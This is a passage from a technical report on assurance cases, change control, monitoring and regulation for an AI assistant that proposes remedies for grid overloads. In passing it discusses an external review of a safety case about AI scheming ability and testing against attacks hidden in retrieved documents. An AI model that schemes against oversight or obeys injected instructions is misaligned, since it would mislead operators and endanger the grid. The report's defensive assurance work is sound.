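| 4. Operators reject at least 70% of wrong proposals in time | 80 of 100 planted errors caught in the simulator, which supports a lower limit of about 70% | Operators may check less carefully after months without an error |
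| 5. Line ratings, network records and measurements are correct | An audit of the records and calibration of the meters | Nobody has inspected the lines themselves |

Sub-claims 2 and 4 give the number in the top claim. If 1% of proposals are wrong and operators miss 30% of those, wrong approved commands make up

0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003, or one in 333.

Operators in a control room with 54 ordinary overloads a year would approve a wrong command about once in six years. The utility still has to justify accepting this rate. It could point to the relays, which protect the line regardless of the command, and to simulator sessions in which operators without the assistant chose a wrong remedy at least as often.

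Sub-claim 5 is the weakest part of the argument because the three sub-claims before it depend on it. The testers would score the 299 cases using the same recorded ratings that the layer and the operator wrongly relied on when line B's real limit was 470 MW. If ratings are wrong in that way in 1% of overloads, the rate of wrong approved commands rises from 0.3% to about 1.3%.

Xia measured how much shared data can undermine a check. When an attacker falsified the readings from solar plants in a simulated local grid, a conventional power-flow check with error detection approved 95% of unsafe requests, while a check that used independent meter readings approved 3.1%. At the same rate of wrongly refused safe requests, comparing the independent readings directly with the voltage limit let through 8% of unsafe requests, while feeding them into the shared estimate of the grid's state let through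 32%. For line B, this suggests that the layer should compare a sag or temperature reading directly with its safe limit instead of feeding it into the state estimator.

The utility could also restrict the assistant to lines with such a sensor or a recently inspected rating. If this reduces rating errors to one overload in 1,000, the total is about 0.4%, which is still more than the top claim allows. The utility should correct the claim to one in 200, or about one wrong command every four years.

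### How a reviewer would attack the case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hostile review of the Gemini safety case. Six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They first read the case separately so that they would not simply adopt each other's views, and they set out to show that the system was unsafe.

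The reviewers found that the case did not define "severe harm". It also did not specify whether the assured system included tools and long-term memory, or which parts of Google would use it. One important premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. As a counterexample, the reviewers cited the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty content update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

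A reviewer of the overload assistant could similarly start by asking whether "version 1" includes the documents that the model retrieves. If it doesn't, anyone who edits a procedure can change the assistant without changing its version. The definition of a wrong command also has a gap, because testers would count the earlier proposal that used up the city's evening reserve as correct.

The evidence would come next in the assurance case. Barrett and colleagues asked whether DeepMind's tests represented the ability in question, and whether the results were robust and would carry over to real use. They judged that the evaluations gave moderate support to narrow claims about the test tasks but only weak support to claims about deployment. Similarly, the 299 overload cases are good evidence about performance in the simulator, but the shadow-mode trial has to show that the simulator resembles the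 control room.

The reviewer could also write a counter-case, an argument for the opposite conclusion. For example, the reviewer might argue that the assistant makes overloads last longer because operators wait up to five minutes for a proposal they could have worked out themselves. The five sub-claims don't rule this out, so the utility would need to compare how long operators take to relieve an overloaded line with and without the assistant.

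Some faults justify refusal before any detailed reading. They include a missing hazard analysis, an undefined top claim or an owner who cannot identify the exact version under review. Barrett and colleagues note that reviewers in close contact with a developer could reject a case early and ask for the missing material. After a full reading, the reviewer should refuse if:

- the only evidence for the line ratings is the records that contain them
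- a known defeater has no risk estimate and nobody has accepted the risk
- the owner could not tell if the supplier replaced the model
- the case does not state which events would end its validity.

### The criticism that cases invite confirmation bias

People trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. This bias is worse because the author of a safety case usually works for the company that wants to use the system. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely approve a decision already made. Feakins and colleagues also discuss the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks that writing safety cases harms developers' reasoning and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence.

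Feakins and colleagues reply that this criticism describes badly made cases. Engineers build a proper case from hazard analysis that starts before development, and they keep adding evidence until the system is retired. This is a fair account of the ideal, but it does not show that companies under commercial pressure achieve it.

The Gemini review is better support for the method, because outsiders found serious gaps using little more than public documents. It is still only one review, and one of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped create the method. It also does not show that the findings changed a deployment decision. A utility can get some of the same benefit by asking someone who did not build the assistant, ideally an operator who dislikes it, to write the counter-case.

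The time needed for review is a harder problem. One round took about four months of full-time work, and a supplier may replace its model about every four months. The utility therefore needs a way to decide which parts of the case a change has invalidated.

### What each change undoes

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) warns that changes to a system or its learned components can invalidate an assurance case that reviewers have already accepted. *AI Change Management for Utilities*, an article by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes changes that may never go through a utility's change process, such as a vendor switching on an extra feature in software the utility approved long before, or staff linking a permitted tool to another data source.

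| Change | Sub-claims that lose support | Work to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's model update | 2 and 4 | All model tests, and operator drills with the new model's errors |
| New prompt | 2, and 4 if the explanations change | All model tests, and a sample of drills |
| New document store | 2 | Tests that retrieve documents, including attacks hidden in the text |
| New grid layout | 2, 3 and 5 | New simulated cases, checks of the layer's grid model and of ratings |

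A model update affects sub-claim 4 because operators learned to recognise the old model's mistakes. A better model may make fewer errors, but those errors may be harder to spot.

The new grid layout is easy to overlook because the assistant itself hasn't changed. Suppose the utility builds another line into the city, and each megawatt moved from west to east now takes 0.4 MW off line B instead of 0.6. The familiar 120 MW redispatch then lowers the flow from 560 to 512 MW, which leaves the line overloaded. The correct amount is now 150 MW. A stored procedure that still recommends 120 MW could lead both the model and the operator to the wrong amount. The enforcement layer would detect the error only if engineers had updated its grid model.

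### Whether CIP-010 catches a silent model update

Ampyx Cyber claims that a supplier's update can alter how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline under CIP-010, NERC's standard on configuration changes for medium- and high-impact systems. This is largely right, but the details depend on where the model runs and which edition of the standard applies.

CIP-010-4, the edition now in force, requires a baseline, a record of each system's configuration. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024) lists the baseline's contents as the operating system or firmware, installed and custom software, network ports and patches. If the supplier hosts the model, an update changes none of these on the utility's own computers, so the baseline stays the same. If the utility runs the model itself, an update changes the baseline if the utility has recorded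 the model's files as software, but not if it treats them as data. A careful utility would record the files and the prompt.

CIP-010-5, which takes over in July 2028, has no baseline. FERC's order allows companies to adopt it early, 6, 12 or 18 months after 26 May 2026, and the first of those dates has passed. NERC's *CIP-010-5* requires a utility to authorise changes that alter the behaviour of certain technical security controls, "as defined by the Responsible Entity", meaning the utility itself. Its examples of changes that may do this include software updates. But a new model that confuses two power stations alters no firewall, password rule or security log, so it would normally fall outside the requirement.

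NERC's rationale also excludes regular signature updates to anti-malware software, because they do not change how the control works. A supplier might argue the same for a refreshed document store, and may well be right under CIP-010-5, which is concerned only with security controls. The argument does not hold for the assistant's safety, because one new document can change its advice.

Detecting the update would not be enough, because a genuine, authorised and fully documented update could pass all of NERC's required checks and still double the rate of wrong proposals. For high-impact systems, NERC requires utilities to test most such changes before they go live, to ensure that the security controls still work. For both tiers, the utility must verify the source and integrity of new software where the supplier provides a way to do so.

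CIP-010 also does not apply to an adviser outside the 15-minute test, and hosted models are hardly practical today for the systems it does cover. Silent updates are therefore most likely in systems that CIP-010 does not cover.

### How IEC 61508 and the AI Act treat the same update

| Rule | What triggers action | Silent update of a hosted model | What the owner must then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-010-4 | A change to the baseline | Usually no trigger | Nothing |
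| CIP-010-5 | A change in how a security control behaves | Usually no trigger | Nothing |
| IEC 61508 | Any change to safety-related software | Breaks the required process, because the change came before the analysis | Analyse the effects and repeat the affected stages |
| EU AI Act | A substantial modification of a high-risk system | Depends on the effect | Carry out a new conformity assessment if the modification is substantial |

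IEC 61508 is the strictest of these, but it applies only if the owner relies on the assistant for a safety function. The standard requires an impact analysis before any change, so the owner could not accept a service that changes without notice.

The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A silent update meets the first condition almost by definition. Whether it affects compliance depends partly on whether the assistant is still as accurate as the provider declared, which nobody can know without retesting it.

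The definition gives a provider a reason to plan for model updates in the first assessment, which could state that a new version enters service only after it passes a specified set of tests. An authority might still object that allowing any future model does not count as foreseeing the change, so the plan should name the supplier, the model family, the tests and the pass marks.

### Fixing the version and testing it again

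The utility should give a single version number to the combination of model, prompt, tools, documents, enforcement rules and grid data. For files on its own servers, it can store a digital fingerprint of each one and have the enforcement layer keep the assistant from starting if any file no longer matches its fingerprint. A planned change to the grid data then requires a new version number, which also starts the review.

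A hosted model needs a contract that fixes the version, plus a check that the supplier has kept to it. Every day, the utility could run 50 stored overloads that the approved version reliably solves. If an update makes the model fail one in ten of these cases, the daily run has only a 0.5% chance of missing the change. If it fails one in fifty, a single run would miss the change 36% of the time. The software should score whether each proposal is acceptable rather than compare its wording, which may vary from day to day even without an update.

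Daily checks are worthwhile because NERC only requires owners of high-impact systems to look for unauthorised changes at least once every 35 days. In a control room with 60 overloads a year, operators could handle about six overloads using a changed model before the next required check.

The regression test set is larger than the daily one and should contain every failure found so far, as well as cases for each known hazard, such as reversed stations, late answers, omitted warnings and false explanations. It shows whether something that used to work has stopped working. It cannot support the 1% figure in sub-claim 2 for long, because staff will adjust the prompt to pass it. Re-approval therefore also requires 299 new cases.

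### Triggers for re-approval

Every change listed in the earlier table should trigger re-approval, and so should any wrong command that an operator approved. Re-approval on a fixed date, such as before each storm season, is also useful because small changes in staff, equipment and weather add up. Someone outside the team that built the assistant should decide whether to re-approve it. That person can review only the sub-claims that lost support, as long as the owner explains why the others still hold.

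A utility that gives the model a new role needs a new assurance case. If it removed operator approval, sub-claim 4 would no longer apply, and wrong proposals alone would lead to wrong commands in up to 1% of overloads instead of 0.3%. At 54 overloads a year, that is up to about one wrong command every two years. An industry opinion piece in OGN, an energy news outlet, similarly argues that handing control to autonomous AI is justified only when the case demonstrates that the system is stable, stays within defined limits, and remains open to monitoring and override.

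### Monitoring, incidents and withdrawal

In service, the utility should track how often the layer refuses a command, operators reject a proposal or an answer arrives late. Changes in the model show up slowly in these figures. If the rate of wrong proposals rose from 1% to 10%, a control room with 54 overloads a year would receive a wrong proposal about every ten weeks, and operators might not recognise it. Running the stored cases daily will usually reveal a changed model much sooner.

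Live monitoring is better at finding changes in the grid. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) recommends software that detects inputs unlike those the developers planned for, because a system's surroundings change during its life. For the assistant, such software could flag a new alarm format, an unfamiliar combination of outages or a flow outside the tested range, and pass the overload straight to the operator. It would not detect a wrong line rating in a situation that looks familiar.

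An incident record should let an engineer replay what happened. Besides the enforcement layer's log, it should include the grid state, the version number, the retrieved documents, what the operator saw and did, and how the overload ended. Near misses should be recorded too, including wrong proposals that operators caught. The engineer should note which sub-claim the incident contradicts. For example, three late storm warnings in a year would count against sub-claim 1 even if no harm followed. NERC requires companies to keep evidence of compliance with CIP-010-5 for three calendar years, which is a sensible minimum for these records.

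The utility should decide in advance which events will take the assistant out of service. Reasonable grounds are an unexplained change in the daily results, a command that got past the enforcement layer, or an approved command that turned out to be wrong for unknown reasons. Any operator on shift should be able to switch the assistant off without asking permission, but only the person who approves new versions should be able to restore it. If the utility stores the model itself, it can usually return to the previous approved version, provided the fault is in the new model and the grid has not changed since. If a supplier hosts the model, it may already have withdrawn the old version. Operators then have to relieve overloads without the assistant until the new version has passed its tests, which could take months.

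## Proposed standards, certification schemes and supervised trials

A utility that writes an assurance case today has to choose its own pass marks, design its own tests and find its own reviewer. Several organisations have proposed ways to share that work, mostly through checks on companies or guidance for their engineers. Nuclear regulators have gone further and begun to describe the evidence they would expect for a particular use in a particular plant.

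### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the main international standard for certifying how an organisation manages AI. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which the organisation controls its AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, choose controls, audit itself and have senior managers review the results. An outside certification body then interviews staff and samples records to check whether it does so.

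The certificate covers the organisation, not any component it makes. Suppose the supplier of the overload assistant logs every reported error, assigns someone to investigate and reviews the log each quarter. An auditor could find this process satisfactory even if the log recorded the assistant regularly confusing two power stations. The standard sets no maximum error rate, and the auditor does not test the assistant on overloads. The first harmonised standard under the EU's AI Act, on quality management, has the same limitation.

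Certification can still help with information that only the supplier has. A supplier with a working management system should be able to identify which version of a model was running on a given day and who approved the change to that version. But companies choose the scope of their own certificates, so a utility should check that the supplier's certificate covers the product it is buying.

### Auditing the developer

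In September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials from the administration's AI task force have since met all six (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

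Auditors have criticised the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it has a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another commercial auditor calls for rules for the profession, partly to keep careless firms from undercutting careful ones. Both writers work for firms that would gain from a larger market for accredited audits, but the objection is sound. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor can choose an undemanding one if there are no agreed rules for the work.

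An audit of the developer could establish whether the company tests new models, restricts who can alter them and keeps old versions available. The utility also needs to know whether one version, used with its own prompt, tools and grid data, gives its operators good enough advice, and even a rigorous audit of the developer would not show this. Similarly, an audit of a relay maker's factory would not reveal that a technician had entered a multiplier of 1 instead of 0.1 on one line. A utility should ask for the developer's audit report and use it to support claims about versions and changes, but not about the quality of the advice.

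### Guidance for infrastructure and power systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is preparing a version of its general AI Risk Management Framework for critical infrastructure. This profile, announced in *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), will be more relevant to control rooms because it will cover operational technology and industrial control systems as well as business computing. The example uses listed by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) include optimisation systems that "degrade gracefully under adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors". The overload assistant needs that kind of fallback when the enforcement layer rejects its proposal or a storm begins.

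The profile could give utilities and suppliers a common list of questions. But the framework is voluntary, and a document written for every kind of infrastructure is unlikely to specify how many overloads an assistant must solve. NIST has invited outsiders to join a working community and comment on drafts, so utilities can still ask for details on supplier disclosure and operator testing.

Classification societies, which inspect and certify ships and offshore equipment, also publish guidance. One of them, DNV, issued a recommended practice for AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, in 2023. The practice is not binding by itself, but a utility can write it into a purchase contract now, without waiting for an international committee. However, DNV sells assurance services, so it has a commercial interest in the method it recommends. A utility that adopts the practice could hire a different firm for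 the assessment.

Engineering bodies have so far produced broader work, such as the IEEE and CIGRE publications mentioned earlier, the revision of IEC 61508, and TS 22440 on AI in functional safety. They would be well placed to develop a standard test of control-room assistants, because both utilities and manufacturers take part in them. The main obstacle is their slow pace. About 17 years will have passed between the second and third editions of IEC 61508, while a supplier may replace its model every four months. A useful standard would therefore have to specify the test and the pass mark but leave the choice of model open.

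### The evidence nuclear regulators expect

Nuclear regulators already decide whether a particular system may run in a particular plant. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, sets out how these three regulators think about AI. It is neither a requirement nor formal guidance, and acceptance by one regulator would not bind the others.

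It sorts AI systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much the AI decides for itself. The examples in the table are from electricity grids.

| Region | Harm from a failure | Role of people | Grid example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimal or none | The AI informs a human decision | Searching old maintenance reports |
| 2 | Minimal or none | The AI acts with little or no intervention | Automatically filing those reports |
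| 3 | Significant | People can verify the output before anyone acts on it | Proposing a redispatch, with time to check it |
| 4 | Significant | People cannot verify the output in time | Closed-loop redispatch |

Regions 3 and 4 differ in the time available for checking, which makes this classification more informative for a control room than a simple distinction between advice and control. The overload assistant fits region 3 because its five-minute limit leaves the operator time to check its proposal. Without that limit, the operator might have only 40 seconds and would still have to approve the command, but in practice the assistant would be in region 4.

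Like TR 5469 at its level C, the regulators consider the extra demands that AI can place on safety systems. In their example, an AI system recommends less turbine maintenance, which causes more turbine trips and therefore more reactor shutdowns. An owner who looked only at the maintenance tool would put it in a low-risk region.

Another of their examples is an AI system that helps reactor operators make decisions in the control room. No specific standard exists for this, so they would expect the plant's owner to carry out a gap analysis by identifying the closest standards, finding where the AI does not fit them, and adding safeguards for the remaining risk. For the overload assistant, a utility could apply its usual acceptance tests to the interface with the EMS, HSE's alarm guidance to the operator's response, and IEC 61508 to any part of the enforcement layer that performs a safety function.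 These would not cover the model's omissions and false explanations, each of which would need its own safeguard and evidence.

The three regulators prefer the simplest technology that will do the job. If an owner uses AI, the regulators suggest using conventional software to limit the AI's inputs and outputs, so that trust rests on the whole system instead of the AI component. They write that no method exists to quantify an AI component's probability of failure, and that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems.

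The regulators are right that nobody can derive a figure that holds in all conditions. The earlier calculation that 299 clean tests support a failure rate below 1% is consistent with this, because the 1% figure does not hold in all conditions. It can still be useful, because the regulators allow for uses in which the consequences of failure are tolerable.

### Why Britain's usual evidence falls short

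Britain's nuclear regulator normally asks for two kinds of evidence about safety software. One is production excellence, the approach IEC 61508 also takes to software. The other is independent confidence-building measures, in which other people thoroughly assess the finished product. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the regulator by consultants, explains why AI weakens both kinds of evidence.

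Good practice for developing AI is still changing quickly. Even perfect compliance with it would provide less assurance than it does for conventional software, because of the traceability and retraining problems described earlier. Independent assessors mostly have to test the model from the outside, and correct answers in two similar cases do not guarantee a correct answer for a case between them. Adelard considers it more practical to treat an AI component's failures as random, although they are systematic in principle. This lends some support to statistical testing, but Adelard doubts that any amount of it could match the confidence available for conventional software. Adelard also considers hallucinations generally impossible to eliminate from language models, so the surrounding system has to detect and correct them.

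In its *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), the consultancy Adelard also proposes an order for introducing AI. The first stage covers systems with minimal safety risk, such as chat assistants for operators and tools that draw attention to particular alarms. Later stages allow AI that conventional monitors can keep within bounds, then AI that is harder to monitor but can fail safely, and finally a few tightly constrained safety-critical uses. Adelard expects the first low-integrity systems to gain acceptance within one to five years. It places critical AI systems in control rooms, and general-purpose AI tools, in a phase covering years three to ten.

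A chat assistant could thus belong to the first stage or have to wait for the last phase, depending on whether the owner can show that its errors do not affect safety. Adelard rates advisory systems as low risk based on their autonomy, but warns that one could still be dangerous if it misled operators about a critical action. It also rates the risk higher when failures are hard to detect. For a system with a minor effect on safety functions, the risk is low if failures are detectable and medium if they are plausible but wrong, as the assistant's invented 530 MW limit was.

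### Supervised trials

In a regulatory sandbox, a company and its regulator examine a proposed use together before the company applies for permission. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Outcomes of nuclear AI regulatory sandbox pilot published* (2023) describes the world's first in nuclear regulation. A more detailed exercise ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and the Office's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) reports the results.

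Four nuclear companies brought applications that inspect welds or characterise radioactive waste. In a series of workshops, regulators, engineers and AI specialists drafted mock assurance cases around three claims: the system's requirements are sufficiently defined, the system meets them at the start, and it will continue to meet them.

The performance targets depended on each system's role. For welds, the AI had to detect at least 90% of the defects that need action, at 95% confidence, which is the existing industry standard. Detecting 29 independent defects in a row would meet this target, by the formula in the section on testing. One waste-sorting model detected only about 80% of its target items, while the careful manual process it might replace makes no sorting errors. A separate gamma detector, which uses no AI, checks the items the model identifies but would not by itself reveal those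 it missed, so the owner needs another safeguard for omissions, as a control room does.

The participants found no fundamental reason why the proposed systems would be incompatible with British nuclear regulation. This is encouraging, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation stresses that the findings are not a formal position and that a separate team would assess any real application. The exercise also covered only models that were trained on labelled data to do a single task and did not learn in service. The regulator points out that a person can check a defect marked on an image more easily than the output of a general-purpose generative model.

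Some of the findings would nevertheless apply to a utility that buys a language model:

- The owner must understand the product well enough to judge it, and remains legally accountable even if a supplier takes on some of the governance work.
- An impact assessment should decide how much to revalidate after a change.
- If the model's reliability is very uncertain at first, the owner should start with strict controls and relax them only as evidence accumulates.

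An international exercise reached similar conclusions about monitoring reactors in real time. Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026) reports that regulators, plant owners and technologists studied an AI system for detecting anomalies. They concluded that explanations alone are not enough for uses with serious consequences, and suggested checking the AI's output against fixed rules or physical models. They also recommended that a group write technical guidance on topics such as validation and how to express uncertainty.

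A grid regulator could run a similar trial with the overload assistant. Examining the claim about requirements would quickly reveal that the utility's definition of a wrong command left out the city's evening reserve. Simulated overloads would test the claim about initial performance, and deliberately changing the model would show whether the daily checks detect the change. However, such trials take a lot of staff time. Britain's nuclear sandboxes have depended on competitive government grants, and the nuclear regulator is considering industry funding, a lighter process or industry-led trials. If the industry pays, it becomes more important to keep a separate team for the later assessment.

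### Gaps that remain

No proposal sets a tolerable rate of wrong advice for a grid control room, so a utility has to justify its own figure, whereas the weld inspectors had an industry standard to meet. No proposal requires an outside body to approve a grid assistant before use, either. Grid regulators could not simply copy the nuclear model, because they would need staff who understand both AI and control rooms, and reviewing every minor tool would waste their time. Regulators could limit approval to closed-loop use and to recommendations that operators have too little time to check.

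Utilities also lack a shared collection of test cases and near misses. One control room would need about five years to collect the 299 cases, but ten could collect them together in six months. The pooled results would apply to a utility only if it used the same version of the assistant in similar conditions, but a record of how assistants have failed elsewhere would help any utility write better tests.

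| Gap | Closest proposal | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements for AI in functional safety | TS 22440 | Disclosure duties for suppliers of general-purpose models |
| Proving that a hosted model meets NERC's security rules | The 100-series | Any check on the model's advice |
| Information about the model's versions and changes | ISO/IEC 42001 and developer audits | A duty to share it with the utility |
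| A common list of risks for infrastructure owners | NIST's profile | Pass marks for particular uses |
| A method for uses that no standard covers | The nuclear regulators' gap analysis, DNV's recommended practice | A grid regulator that requires it |
| Regulators' experience with control-room assistants | Sandboxes | A trial with a language model on a grid |
| Deciding what to retest after an update | The impact assessment recommended after the British sandbox | Agreed tests for a replaced language model |
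| Operators' ability to spot the model's mistakes | Training recommended by nuclear regulators | A required test of that ability |
| A tolerable rate of wrong advice | None | A figure for each kind of use |
| Outside approval of a high-consequence grid assistant | None | A body with the authority and skills |
| Shared test cases and near misses | None | An organisation to collect and protect them |
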